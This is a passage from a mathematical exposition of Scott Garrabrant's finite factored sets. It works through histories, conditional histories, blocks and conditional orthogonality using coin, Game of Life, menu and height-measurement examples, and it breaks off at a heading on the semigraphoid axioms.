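The two flips can also describe a symbol on a page. The first digit is the number printed, 0 or 1, and the second is its colour, with 0 for blue and 1 for green. Garrabrant uses such a symbol to restate a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. The symbol is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Bleen symbols are the outcomes 00 and 11, so the variable V is whether the symbol is bleen or grue.

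(Goodman's own version used the time at which someone examines an object in place of the number.)

The length of the definitions can't show whether blue and green or bleen and grue are the natural concepts, because the definitions are equally long in both directions. Bleen and grue look artificial because their definitions combine colour and number. Someone who grew up with them would define "blue" as "a bleen 0 or a grue 1" and "green" as "a grue 0 or a bleen 1", and could therefore make the same complaint about colour.

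A factorization determines which variables come first. If number and colour are the factors, each has only itself in its history, while grueness has both. Number and colour are then strictly before grueness, and Garrabrant calls them primitive and grueness derived. If number and grueness are the factors, colour is derived. The formal theory allows either speaker's factorization, and only outside evidence, such as the probabilities, can favour one.

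In his interview with Filan, Garrabrant compares factors to prime numbers. Only constant variables are strictly before a factor, just as only 1 properly divides a prime. The comparison is limited because some variables that are not factors also have only constants strictly before them. For example, on the die with parity and pair as factors, whether the roll is in the top pair has the same history as the pair itself. Under the trivial factorization of the symbol, colour, number and grueness all have the history {D}, so none counts as more primitive than the others.

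Garrabrant claims only that being primitive in this sense is part of what makes a concept good for thinking about the world.

### The Game of Life

In his 2021 talk, Garrabrant tried these definitions on John Conway's Game of Life, where it is clear what should come before what. The game runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The starting board therefore determines everything that follows.

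The rows and columns of the starting board run from −n to n. Cells at the edge have neighbours off the board, so Garrabrant follows only the cells whose state the starting board determines. This region shrinks by one cell on every side at each step. For n = 2, it has 25 cells at the start, nine after one step and one after two. S is the set of all possible computations, one for each starting board, so in this case it has 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 elements. Each starting cell gives one factor with two values, alive and dead.

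Whether a given cell is alive at time t is a variable on S. Its history consists of the starting cells at most t rows and t columns away, a square of (2t + 1)² cells. These cells are enough to determine the variable because influence spreads at most one cell per step.

For t = 1, changing one factor at a time shows that every cell in the square matters. If exactly two neighbours are alive, the centre cell keeps its current state, so the centre matters. If the centre is dead and exactly two of the other seven neighbours are alive, the centre comes to life exactly when the remaining neighbour is alive, so each neighbour matters too. All nine cells therefore belong to the history. Garrabrant reports that he built small patterns in the game to check that every cell in his histories could make a difference.

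Take a board with n = 5, which has 121 starting cells, and colour three later cells red, blue and green, as Garrabrant does in his talk:

| Cell | Row, column | Time | Starting cells in its history |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0, 0 | 1 | rows −1 to 1, columns −1 to 1 (9 cells) |
| blue | 0, 1 | 2 | rows −2 to 2, columns −1 to 3 (25 cells) |
| green | 0, 4 | 1 | rows −1 to 1, columns 3 to 5 (9 cells) |

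The red square lies inside the blue square, so red is strictly before blue. The red and green squares don't overlap, so red and green are orthogonal. Blue and green share three starting cells in column 3, which makes them entangled.

One cell is strictly before another if it has an earlier time and neither their row distance nor their column distance exceeds the number of time steps between them. Two cells are orthogonal if their row distance or their column distance is greater than the sum of their times. Garrabrant compares a history to a past light cone in physics, the region of space and time from which a signal could have reached an event. When one event can influence another, the earlier event's cone lies inside the later one's.

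The agreement with clock time holds for single cells but not for whole boards. By the law for common refinements, the history of all the surviving cells at time t is the union of their squares, which covers the entire starting board. The board at time 1 therefore has the same history as the board at time 0, so neither is strictly before the other.

The result also depends on taking the starting cells as factors. In the comments on his talk, Garrabrant agreed that a large Game of Life computation has an enormous number of factorizations, each giving a different meaning to "before". He illustrated the choice with a system of two cells. At each step the first cell stays the same, and the second becomes 0 if the two cells match and 1 if they differ.

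If the cells start as X and Y, after one step they are X and V, and after two steps they are X and Y again. Taking the cells at time 0 as factors gives the first row of the coin table, in which V comes after Y. Taking the cells at time 1 gives the second row, in which Y comes after V. The rule runs equally well in both directions, so it doesn't favour either choice. Probabilities can favour one, as with the biased coins in the previous section, because unfair cells that are independent at time 0 are dependent at time 1.

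## Conditional history when two coins are known to agree

Suppose we flip the two coins again and someone reports that they match. The outcome is then in the event E = {00, 11}. The flips X and Y are the factors, so the history of X was {X} before the report. What should its history be given E?

Conditional history can't be defined as the smallest set of factors that determines X inside E, because no such set exists here. The set {X} determines the first flip, and so does {Y}, since the coins match. A smallest set would have to be contained in both, so it would have to be empty. But the empty set doesn't determine the first flip, which can still be heads or tails.

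If we chose {X} as the history of X given E because it looks more natural, orthogonality would no longer imply independence. By the same reasoning, the history of Y would be {Y}, so the flips would be orthogonal given E. But if the coins are fair, each shows heads with probability 1/2 given E, and both show heads with probability 1/2, whereas independence would require 1/4.

The existence proof in the previous section fails here because it mixes outcomes twice and assumes that each mixture is possible. For example, s = 00 and t = 11 are both in E, but taking the first flip from t and the second from s gives 10, which E rules out. The proof would then mix 10 with another outcome. To fix this, we accept a set of factors only if mixing two outcomes in E along it always gives an outcome in E.

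### A second condition

For a variable U, let U|E be the partition of E formed by intersecting each part of U with E and dropping any empty sets. Garrabrant calls a partition of a subset of S a subpartition and the subset its domain. In the example, X|E = {{00}, {11}}, and Y|E is the same subpartition. V, which records whether the flips match, is constant on E, so V|E = {E}. Because X|E = Y|E, any definition that depends only on the subpartition must give X and Y the same history given E.

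For a set C of factors, let E_C be the set of combinations of values that the factors in C take somewhere in E, and let E_rest be the same for the remaining factors. C generates U given E if it meets two conditions:

1. The factors in C determine U inside E. That is, any two outcomes in E that agree on every factor in C lie in the same part of U.
2. E = E_C × E_rest. That is, every combination in E_C occurs in E together with every combination in E_rest.

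The conditional history h(U|E) is the smallest set of factors that generates U given E. This is the 2024 form of the definition. *A Theory of Structural Independence* calls the second condition the rectangle condition. When a set of factors C satisfies it, C disintegrates E.

E is always contained in E_C × E_rest, so for finite sets the second condition holds exactly when |E| = |E_C| × |E_rest|. For the matching coins, {X} fails this condition because each flip takes two values in E, so the product has four elements while E has two. {Y} fails for the same reason. The empty set satisfies the second condition, because an empty set of factors has exactly one combination of values (the empty one), but it doesn't determine X. Only {X, Y} satisfies both conditions, so h(X|E) = h(Y|E) = {X, Y}. These histories overlap, as they should when the coins are known to agree. The history of V given E is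 empty.

The product has a probabilistic meaning, which *A Theory of Structural Independence* gives as the reason for requiring it. Suppose the factors are independent and every outcome has positive probability. If E is a product, a combination c in E_C and a combination r in E_rest occur together, given E, with probability

P(c)P(r) / (P(E_C)P(E_rest)),

so the factors in C are independent of the rest given E. If E is not a product, some c and r each occur in E but never together. Each has positive probability given E, and their joint probability is zero, so they are dependent. Condition 2 therefore holds exactly when the event leaves the factors inside C independent of the factors outside it.

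This match between rectangles and independence holds for finite spaces. The same paper gives a counterexample for infinite spaces, where we can no longer condition on a variable one event at a time.

### The same definition with mixtures

Garrabrant's 2021 definition uses the chimera function χ_C(s, t), which takes the factors in C from s and the others from t. C generates U given E if, for all s and t in E, χ_C(s, t) is in E and in the same part of U as s. This single requirement contains both conditions above.

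To see this, consider all mixtures of two outcomes in E. Each takes its C-values from some outcome in E and its other values from some outcome in E, and every such pairing occurs, so the set of mixtures is E_C × E_rest. Therefore, every mixture is in E exactly when E_C × E_rest is no larger than E, which is condition 2.

Now suppose condition 2 holds. Then for any s and t in E, χ_C(s, t) and s are outcomes in E that agree on C, so if C determines U inside E, they have the same value of U. Conversely, if s and t in E agree on C, then χ_C(s, t) = t, so by the 2021 definition t is in the same part of U as s. So C determines U inside E, which is condition 1.

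When E is the whole of S, every mixture lies in E, so condition 2 holds for every C. The definition then reduces to the one for ordinary histories.

### A smallest set exists again

The two mixing steps of the earlier proof still work, because mixing two elements of E along a generating set gives an element of E. Let C and D both generate U given E, and take any s and t in E. Then u = χ_D(s, t) is in E and has the same value of U as s, so v = χ_C(u, t) is also in E and has that same value. Since v is χ_{C∩D}(s, t), C ∩ D generates U given E. The full set B always generates U given E, because mixing along B returns s, so we can again intersect all the generating sets, and the result is h(U|E).

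The union C ∪ D also generates U given E. If u = χ_D(s, t) as before, then χ_C(s, u) takes the factors in C or D from s and the others from t. This element is in E and has the same value of U as s.

When we condition on an event, adding factors to a set that generates a variable can stop it from generating that variable. This can't happen without an event, since more information can't make a variable harder to determine. Suppose we flip three coins, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and let E be the event that the second and third match, so that E = {000, 011, 100, 111}. The set {X₁} generates X₁ given E, because changing the first flip never takes an outcome out of E. The set {X₁, X₂} doesn't, because it includes X₂ but not X₃, and E requires those two to match. For example, taking the first two flips from 000 and the third from 111 gives 001, which is not in E. If we add X₃ as well, the resulting set {X₁,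 X₂, X₃} generates X₁ given E.

Most of the laws of history still hold given E. If U|E is coarser than W|E, then U's history given E is a subset of W's. The history of U ∨ W given E is the union of their two histories given E. The proof needs the fact about unions, since this union must also disintegrate E. A variable has an empty history given E exactly when it is constant on E. The exception is the law that each factor's history contains only that factor, which fails for the matching coins.

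Garrabrant extends both orthogonality and "before" to subpartitions, again by comparing histories. By this definition, each flip is before the other given that the coins match. He is unsure whether comparing subpartitions with different domains has any philosophical meaning. He uses orthogonality between subpartitions mainly to define conditional orthogonality, and he leaves their order in time mostly unexplored.

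### Finding the blocks

Searching for a smallest set by hand is tedious, but part of the work can be shared between variables. Condition 2 doesn't involve U, so we can work out once which factors E requires us to include or leave out together, and reuse the answer for every variable.

A block of factors given E is a nonempty set of factors that disintegrates E and has no smaller nonempty subset that also disintegrates E. For the three coins above, the blocks are {X₁} and {X₂, X₃}. Garrabrant proves that, for any nonempty event, every factor belongs to exactly one block.

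If two sets disintegrate E, so does their intersection, by the mixing argument with U left out. The complement of a disintegrating set C also disintegrates E, because swapping C with the rest doesn't change the product. Take a factor b, and let K be the intersection of all the disintegrating sets that contain b, so K disintegrates E. Suppose a smaller nonempty set D inside K also disintegrated E. If D contained b, it would be one of the sets we intersected, so K couldn't be larger than D. If D didn't contain b, then K with D removed would contain b and disintegrate E, so K couldn't be larger than that set either. K is therefore a block. Two different blocks can't overlap, because their intersection would disintegrate E and be smaller than at least one of them.

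It follows that every disintegrating set is a union of blocks, and so is every conditional history. This gives a procedure:

1. List the ways to split the factors into two groups, and keep the splits for which |E| = |E_C| × |E_rest|.
2. Put two factors in the same block if none of these splits separates them.
3. For each block, look for two outcomes in E that differ only on factors in the block and have different values of U. If such a pair exists, include the block in h(U|E).

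The last step works because E is the product of the combinations its blocks allow. E is therefore itself a factored set, with one factor for each block that can still vary, and a factor belongs to an ordinary history exactly when changing it alone can change the variable. *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, which introduces a bachelor's thesis on the theory, mentions a similar alternative definition that uses a factor space induced by the event. According to the thesis, this approach makes some proofs shorter and more intuitive.

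A factor that takes only one value in E forms a block on its own. No variable can depend on it inside E, so it is never in a conditional history given E.

We can test this on the die from the first section, whose factors are parity, with two values, and pair, with three. If the roll is at most 4, then E = {1, 2, 3, 4}, and parity and pair each take two values. Since 2 × 2 = 4, the size of E, they form separate blocks. If the roll is not a six, E has five elements, parity takes two values and pair takes three. Since 2 × 3 is not 5, they form one block. The earlier calculation with probabilities gave the same pattern. More generally, if E has a prime number of elements, as in the second case, all the factors that vary in E belong to one block, because the numbers of combinations in the blocks multiply to |E|.

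### Four bits, one of the first three equal to 1

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Garrabrant for AXRP, found the definition of conditional orthogonality very confusing and worked out an example to explain it. His set consists of points with four coordinates, each between −2 and 2, and his event requires the first three to add up to 1. He suggests picturing the event as a flat sheet of metal leaning across the corner of a room. For a point on the sheet, the distances from the walls and floor constrain one another, but the fourth coordinate, time, can take any value in its range.

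Four bits are enough for a finite version. Let S contain all 16 strings of four bits, with the bits X₁, X₂, X₃ and X₄ as factors, and let E be the event that exactly one of the first three bits is 1:

E = {1000, 1001, 0100, 0101, 0010, 0011}.

There are seven ways to split four factors into two groups. E has six elements, so a split remains possible only if its two counts multiply to 6.

| Split | Combinations in E | Product |
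|---|---|---|
| X₁ / X₂, X₃, X₄ | 2 and 6 | 12 |
| X₂ / X₁, X₃, X₄ | 2 and 6 | 12 |
| X₃ / X₁, X₂, X₄ | 2 and 6 | 12 |
| X₄ / X₁, X₂, X₃ | 2 and 3 | 6 |
| X₁, X₂ / X₃, X₄ | 3 and 4 | 12 |
| X₁, X₃ / X₂, X₄ | 3 and 4 | 12 |
| X₂, X₃ / X₁, X₄ | 3 and 4 | 12 |

Only the split that isolates X₄ remains, so the blocks are {X₁, X₂, X₃} and {X₄}. The outcomes 1000 and 0100 differ only in the first block and have different values of X₁. Changing X₄ alone never changes X₁. So h(X₁|E) = {X₁, X₂, X₃}, and the same steps give h(X₄|E) = {X₄}. These histories are disjoint, so X₁ and X₄ are orthogonal given E. X₁ and X₂ were orthogonal before conditioning on E but are not orthogonal given E, because their histories given E are identical.

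We can confirm the first history directly from the definition. The set {X₁, X₂, X₃} generates X₁ given E, because E places no restriction on the fourth bit. The history must therefore be this set or one of its seven proper subsets, all of which fail:

| Candidate | Determines X₁ in E? | From s | Others from t | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no factors | no | 1000 | 0100 | 0100, in E |
| X₁ | yes | 1000 | 0100 | 1100, not in E |
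| X₂ | no | 0100 | 1000 | 1100, not in E |
| X₃ | no | 0010 | 1000 | 1010, not in E |
| X₁, X₂ | yes | 1000 | 0010 | 1010, not in E |
| X₁, X₃ | yes | 1000 | 0100 | 1100, not in E |
| X₂, X₃ | yes | 0100 | 1000 | 1100, not in E |

The first bit is 1 exactly when the next two are both 0, so {X₁} and {X₂, X₃} each determine it. The two sets have no factor in common, so condition 1 alone would leave the same ambiguity as with the coins.

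The row for {X₁} illustrates the second condition. Some strings in E begin with 1 and some end with 100, yet 1100 is not in E. Checking the first bit and the last three bits separately therefore isn't enough, because membership in E depends on all three constrained bits together. When the split puts these bits on the same side, checking each side separately gives the right answer.

For X₄, the only candidate smaller than {X₄} is the empty set, which can't tell 1000 from 1001.

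### How an event changes a history

Conditioning can shrink a history, leave it alone or enlarge it. Two coins are enough to show all three:

| Variable | Event | Ordinary history | History given the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| first flip | second flip is tails | {X} | {X} |
| first flip | flips match | {X} | {X, Y} |
| whether the flips match | first flip is heads | {X, Y} | {Y} |
| whether the flips match | flips match | {X, Y} | none |
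| both heads | first flip is heads | {X, Y} | {Y} |
| both heads | first flip is tails | {X, Y} | none |

As the last two rows show, the conditional history of "both heads" contains the second flip if the first flip came up heads, but is empty if it came up tails. Its ordinary history always contains the second flip.

Conditioning can also remove one factor from a history and add another. With three coins, let U record whether the first two flips match, so that its history is {X₁, X₂}. Let E be the event that the first flip is tails and the other two flips match, which leaves only the outcomes 000 and 011. Inside E, the first flip is constant, so U depends only on the second, which must match the third. The history of U given E is therefore {X₂, X₃}.

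There is a limit to how much a history can grow. Write h(E) for the history of the yes-or-no variable with parts E and its complement. Then

h(U|E) ⊆ h(U) ∪ h(E).

The factors in the set on the right determine both U and whether the outcome is in E. If s and t are in E, a mixture that takes all these factors from s and the rest from t is also in E and has the same value of U as s. So the set generates U given E, and the conditional history is a subset of it.

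The history doesn't always reach this limit. Suppose there are four coins, and E is the event that the first two match and the last two match. All four flips are in h(E), but the blocks are {X₁, X₂} and {X₃, X₄}, so h(X₁|E) is only {X₁, X₂}. Adding the whole of h(E) to every history would make the first and third flips appear not to be orthogonal given E, even though learning that one pair matches gives no information about the other pair.

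If U is orthogonal to the yes-or-no variable for E, conditioning on E leaves U's history unchanged. Garrabrant proves a more general version as a lemma. In this simple case, mixing along h(U) takes every factor in h(E) from t, so the mixture stays in E, and h(U) still generates U. No smaller set D generates U within E. D doesn't generate U without conditioning, so two outcomes in S agree on D but differ in U. Giving both the h(E) values of some outcome in E moves them into E without changing U, because U doesn't depend on those factors. They still agree on D, so D doesn't determine U inside E either.

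Two coins have 15 nonempty events. Nine are products, such as "first flip heads", and leave the two factors in separate blocks. The other six, which tie the factors together, are the two diagonals {00, 11} and {01, 10} and the four events that rule out a single outcome. With three coins, 27 of the 255 nonempty events leave every factor in a block of its own, and with four coins only 81 of 65,535 do. With many coins, a randomly chosen event will almost always create some dependence. But the events people condition on are usually much simpler, such as the value of one measurement, so these counts are a poor guide to how often dependence arises in practice.

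### Why the second condition leaves out the variable

In an online comment to Garrabrant, a reader questioned condition 2 of the definition. The reader found condition 1 intuitive, because it lets a history drop whatever one can infer from E. Histories also need to grow, since conditioning on a collider in a causal graph makes its causes dependent, but condition 2 seemed to the reader to add the extra factors artificially. It refers only to E, and the reader expected it to refer to a particular variable as well if its purpose is to record that variable's new dependences.

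A separate exchange about Filan's example suggests an answer. Filan thought it strange that X₁ and X₂ would fail to be orthogonal even if the coordinates could be any real numbers. With no bounds, any values of X₁ and X₂ can occur together, since X₃ can make up the difference. A commenter replied that orthogonality requires more than compatible values. The coordinates come with a collection of "surgeries", each of which changes only one coordinate of a point. Inside E, X₁ can't be changed alone, because X₁, X₂ and X₃ must add up to 1. It is still possible to change only X₄, or to change X₁, X₂ and X₃ together to new values that add up to 1.

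On this account, the changes that remain possible depend only on E, and the blocks are the smallest sets of factors that one can change without changing the rest. The variable matters only in condition 1, which selects the blocks whose changes affect it. For the matching coins, {X, Y} is the only block, whatever the variable. The first flip depends on that block, so its history is {X, Y}, while V doesn't depend on it within E and has an empty history. Condition 2 has different consequences for different variables because a variable may depend on some blocks and not on others.

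Bits can reproduce Filan's unbounded case. Take three bits and let E = {000, 011, 101, 110}, the outcomes with an even number of 1s. All four combinations of X₁ and X₂ occur in E. But any split of the three bits into two groups leaves one bit, which takes 2 values in E, and a pair, which takes 4. The product is 8, while E has only 4 outcomes, so the three bits form one block and h(X₁|E) = h(X₂|E) = {X₁, X₂, X₃}.

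X₁ and X₂ are independent given E if the bits are fair, but not if each bit is 1 with probability 0.1. In that case, 000 has probability 0.729 and the other three outcomes in E have probability 0.009 each, so E has probability 0.756. Given E, X₁ is 1 with probability 0.018/0.756 = 1/42, and so is X₂. Both are 1 with probability 0.009/0.756 = 1/84, far more than the 1/42 × 1/42 = 1/1,764 that independence would require. Filan is right that the result is strange, but a definition based only on compatible values would give the wrong answer for biased bits.

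In Filan's example, one could allow a new surgery that changes two coordinates at once, raising X₁ and lowering X₂ by the same amount to keep the sum at 1. The commenter objected that this surgery is invented and doesn't come from the original coordinates. With the even bits, one could flip X₁ and X₃ together and treat X₁ and X₂ as the factors of E, since they form a grid on its four elements. But X₁ and X₃ also form a grid on E, and so do X₂ and X₃. These are the three grids on a four-element set described earlier, and neither E nor the original factors give a reason to choose one over the others.

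## Conditional orthogonality in two measurements of one height

Two variables are orthogonal given an event E if their histories given E have no factor in common. Often we want to condition on a variable instead of a single event. A doctor might ask whether two symptoms are related once we know the patient's age, whatever that age is. Garrabrant therefore defines X and Y to be orthogonal given a partition Z if they are orthogonal given every part of Z:

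h(X|z) ∩ h(Y|z) = ∅ for every part z of Z.

X has a separate history for each part of Z, so "the history of X given Z" is not a single set of factors. A menu of six items shows how the histories can differ. Rohin Shah uses it in his *Alignment Newsletter* to explain factorizations, with food type and temperature as the factors:

| | Hot | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| **Drink** | chai | sprite |
| **Dessert** | lava cake | strawberry sorbet |
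| **Savoury** | lasagna | caesar salad |

Both drinks have one-word names and both desserts have two-word names, so the number of words in an item's name has an empty history in the drink and dessert parts. In the savoury part its history is {temperature}, because the hot dish has a one-word name and the cold dish has a two-word name. The first letter of the name has the history {temperature} in all three parts. The number of words and the first letter are therefore orthogonal given "drink" and given "dessert", but not given "savoury". Because they are not orthogonal in every part, they are not orthogonal given food type.

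*A Theory of Structural Independence* defines the history of X given Z as a function that assigns a set of factors to each outcome, and this set can vary with the value of Z. This definition is necessary for infinite spaces, where each value of Z may have probability zero.

If Z is the indiscrete partition, its only part is S, and orthogonality given Z is ordinary orthogonality. If Z is the discrete partition, each part contains one outcome, so every history is empty and any two variables are orthogonal given Z.

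### Bob and Charlie measure Alice

Filan followed his four-coordinate example with one in which Bob and Charlie both measure Alice's height, using instruments with independent errors. For a small version, suppose that Alice is 170, 171 or 172 cm tall, and that each instrument reads either 1 cm too low or 1 cm too high. The factors are height, Bob's error and Charlie's error, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 outcomes. Here are the readings in each outcome, with Bob's first:

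| Height | Both low | Bob low, Charlie high | Bob high, Charlie low | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 169, 169 | 169, 171 | 171, 169 | 171, 171 |
| 171 | 170, 170 | 170, 172 | 172, 170 | 172, 172 |
| 172 | 171, 171 | 171, 173 | 173, 171 | 173, 173 |

Height and the two readings do not form a factorization. There are three heights and five possible values for each reading, so a factorization would need 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 outcomes, but most of these combinations are impossible. For example, Bob can't read 173 if Alice is 170 cm tall.

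Bob's reading is the height plus his error, and changing either one alone changes the reading. Its history is therefore {height, Bob's error}. Likewise, the history of Charlie's reading is {height, Charlie's error}. The histories share the height, so the readings are not orthogonal. For example, if Bob gets 169 cm, Alice must be 170 cm tall, so Charlie can't get 173 cm.

Now suppose we learn that Alice is 171 cm tall. Four outcomes remain, and each error can still take either value whatever the other error is. Each factor is therefore in a block of its own. The height is fixed, so Bob's reading depends only on Bob's error and Charlie's reading only on Charlie's error. The readings' histories given this height are {Bob's error} and {Charlie's error}, which are disjoint. The same is true if Alice is 170 or 172 cm tall, so the readings are orthogonal given height.

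The two readings are not orthogonal given a variable coarser than Alice's height, such as whether she is taller than 170 cm. If she is, her height can still be 171 or 172 cm, and both readings depend on which it is.

The readings also stop being orthogonal if we learn both the height and whether the readings agree. For example, if Alice is 171 cm tall and the readings agree, either both errors are low or both are high. The errors now form one block, so both readings have the history {Bob's error, Charlie's error}. Two variables can therefore be orthogonal given Z without being orthogonal given a variable that is coarser or finer than Z.

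### What Bob's reading does to the height

Suppose instead that we don't know the height, but we do know that Bob read 171. Either Alice is 170 cm tall and Bob's instrument read high, or she is 172 cm tall and it read low. Charlie's error can take either value in both cases, so four outcomes remain. There are three ways to split the factors into two groups:

| Split | Combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
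| height / both errors | 2 and 4 | 8 |
| Bob's error / height, Charlie's error | 2 and 4 | 8 |
| Charlie's error / height, Bob's error | 2 and 2 | 4 |

Only the last product equals the number of outcomes, so the blocks are {height, Bob's error} and {Charlie's error}. Given a reading of 171, the height and Bob's error both have the history {height, Bob's error}, so they are no longer orthogonal.

Charlie's reading depends on the height, so its history given this event contains all three factors. Before we knew Bob's reading, Charlie's was orthogonal to Bob's error and gave no information about it. Now they are not orthogonal, so a second instrument can reveal an error in the first. If Bob reads 171 and Charlie reads 173, Alice must be 172 cm tall, so Bob's instrument read low.

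The other four readings have a different effect. A reading of 169, for example, is possible only if Alice is 170 cm tall and Bob's instrument read low. It determines both factors, so neither can appear in a history:

| Bob's reading | Outcomes | History of height | History of Bob's error | History of Charlie's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 169 | 2 | none | none | {Charlie's error} |
| 170 | 2 | none | none | {Charlie's error} |
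| 171 | 4 | {height, Bob's error} | {height, Bob's error} | all three factors |
| 172 | 2 | none | none | {Charlie's error} |
| 173 | 2 | none | none | {Charlie's error} |

Height and Bob's error are orthogonal given four of the five readings but not given the reading of 171, so they are not orthogonal given Bob's reading as a variable.

### Why every part counts

Let X and Y be two coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let Z record whether both are 1. The parts of Z are {11} for "yes" and {00, 01, 10} for "no".

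Given "yes", there is only one outcome, so both histories are empty and the coins are orthogonal. Given "no", there are three outcomes, but each coin still takes two values. All combinations of those values would make 2 × 2 = 4 outcomes, so the coins form one block, and both have the history {X, Y}. They are not orthogonal given "no", so they are not orthogonal given Z.

Probabilities show why one good part isn't enough. If the coins are fair, each is 1 with probability 1/3 given "no". If they were also independent given "no", both would be 1 with probability 1/9, but "no" means that they aren't both 1. Someone who plans to ask whether both coins are 1 can't assume that the coins will be independent given the answer, because the answer may be "no".

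For two coins, we can check every possible Z. X and Y are orthogonal given an event exactly when the event is a product, so they are orthogonal given Z exactly when every part of Z is a product. This holds for 8 of the 15 partitions of the four outcomes. Each of the other 7 has a part that is not a product, but in 6 of them X and Y are still orthogonal given at least one other part.

It is also a mistake to combine the histories from different parts into one set. Suppose Bob and Charlie share two measuring tapes, A and B, with independent errors, and flip a coin. On heads Bob uses A and Charlie uses B, and on tails they swap. Given the height and heads, Bob's reading has the history {A's error} and Charlie's has {B's error}. Given the height and tails, these histories are swapped. The two histories are disjoint in every part, so the readings are orthogonal given the height and the coin. If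 we combined the histories for heads and tails, each reading would have the history {A's error, B's error}, and we would wrongly conclude that the readings are not orthogonal.

If we know the height but not the coin, the readings are not orthogonal, because both depend on the coin and on both tapes. For example, suppose the coin is fair, tape A reads low with probability 0.9 and tape B reads low with probability 0.1. Each person then gets a low reading with probability 0.5. Both readings are low with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but this would be 0.25 if they were independent. If Bob gets a low reading, he probably had tape A, so Charlie is less likely to get one too.

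### Twelve strings of two or three bits

In an example from Garrabrant's 2021 paper, conditioning adds a factor to one history and removes factors from another, and this makes the two variables orthogonal. S contains the eight strings of three bits and the four strings of two bits. It has three factors:

- X′ is the first bit, 0 or 1;
- V′ is whether the first two bits match;
- Z′ is the third bit, which can be 0, 1 or missing.

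There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, and each determines one string. The second bit, Y′, is not a factor, because X′ and V′ determine it. Let L be the last bit of the string. If the string has three bits, Z′ determines L, and if it has two, L equals Y′.

| First two bits | V′ | Y′ | L if Z′ = 0 | L if Z′ = 1 | L if Z′ is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | match | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | differ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
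| 10 | differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | match | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without conditioning, the history of X′ is {X′}, the history of V′ is {V′}, and the history of Y′ is {X′, V′}. The history of L contains all three factors, since changing any one of them can change the last bit. Changing only Z′ can turn 000 into 001. Changing only X′ turns 00 into 11, because the bits must still match, and changing only V′ turns 00 into 01. X′ and L are therefore not orthogonal, because both of their histories contain X′.

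Now let the second bit be 0, which leaves the six strings 000, 001, 00, 100, 101 and 10. Z′ takes three values, and X′ and V′ together take two combinations, which gives 3 × 2 = 6, so separating Z′ from the other factors is allowed. Separating either X′ or V′ from the others gives 2 × 6 = 12, so neither of those splits is allowed. The blocks are {X′, V′} and {Z′}.

X′ still varies, so its history grows to {X′, V′}. L is 1 exactly when Z′ is 1, so its history shrinks to {Z′}. If the second bit is 1, the blocks are the same, and L is 0 exactly when Z′ is 0. X′ and L are therefore orthogonal given Y′, because their histories are disjoint given either value of Y′.

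Here are all the histories, including those given the last bit. They happen to be the same for both values of the variable we condition on:

| Variable | No conditioning | Given Y′ | Given L |
|---|---|---|---|
| X′ | {X′} | {X′, V′} | {X′, V′, Z′} |
| V′ | {V′} | {X′, V′} | {X′, V′, Z′} |
| Y′ | {X′, V′} | none | {X′, V′, Z′} |
| L | {X′, V′, Z′} | {Z′} | none |

V′ and L also become orthogonal given Y′, while X′ and V′ stop being orthogonal. Conditioning on L makes it impossible to separate any factor from the other two. If L is 0, for example, six strings remain, but separating one factor would require eight, because that factor takes two values and the other two together take four combinations.

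The eight three-bit strings are enough to produce the same pattern if we replace Z′ with a factor W that records whether the last two bits match. Given the second bit, the first bit has the history {X′, V′} and the last bit has the history {W}, so the first and last bits are orthogonal.

The same orthogonality relations hold among the variables X′, V′, Y′ and L in both factored sets, with or without conditioning on Y′, but the two sets allow different probabilities. Suppose that the last bit is 1 with probability 0.2 when the second bit is 0, and with probability 0.9 when the second bit is 1. The twelve strings allow this if Z′ is 1 with probability 0.2, missing with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.1. The eight strings don't, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 when W is independent of the second bit. Only the eight strings allow the last bit to be 1 more often when the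 second bit is 0 than when it is 1, because in the twelve strings a missing third bit can only make the last bit copy the second.

### From orthogonality to time

Garrabrant uses the twelve strings to show that a list of facts about orthogonality is consistent. Let X, Y and L be three bits, and let V record whether X and Y match. The list is:

- X and V are orthogonal;
- X and L are orthogonal given Y, and so are V and L;
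- neither X nor V is orthogonal to L without conditioning;
- Y does not determine L.

He then proves that in every finite factored set where these facts hold, X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before L, so the order doesn't depend on choosing the twelve strings over the eight.

Y and V together determine X, so h(X) ⊆ h(Y) ∪ h(V). Since h(X) and h(V) are disjoint, h(X) ⊆ h(Y). The same argument with X and V swapped gives h(V) ⊆ h(Y). V is not orthogonal to L, so h(V) isn't empty. Its factors are in h(Y) but not in h(X), so X is strictly before Y. X and V together determine Y, so h(Y) = h(X) ∪ h(V).

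We now show that, once we know Y, all the factors in h(Y) lie in one block. Take a factor b from h(X) and a factor c from h(V). Because these histories are disjoint, we can find an outcome where changing b alone flips X and changing c alone flips V. Changing both factors flips both X and V and so leaves Y the same, while changing only one flips Y. So given Y, no allowed split separates b from c. This holds for every such pair and for both values of Y, so no allowed split divides h(Y).

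X still varies when we know Y, so its history given either value of Y contains all of h(Y). L is orthogonal to X given Y, so the history of L given Y contains no factor from h(Y). In other words, factors in h(Y) can affect L only by changing Y.

Some factor in h(X) affects L, because X and L are not orthogonal without conditioning. We can therefore fix the factors outside h(Y) at values for which changing Y changes L. With those values fixed, every factor in h(Y) can change L by changing Y, so h(Y) ⊆ h(L). Since Y doesn't determine L, L must also depend on a factor outside h(Y), which is Z′ in the twelve strings and W in the eight strings.

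## The semigraphoid axioms tested on four equally likely outcomes

The proof that X comes before Y and Y before L used histories at almost every step. Some conclusions about orthogonality can be proved from general rules alone, such as "if X is orthogonal to Y, then Y is orthogonal to X". A relation that obeys four particular rules of this kind is a semigraphoid. Probabilistic independence and conditional orthogonality are both semigraphoids, but they differ on a fifth rule, composition.

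### Where the rules come from

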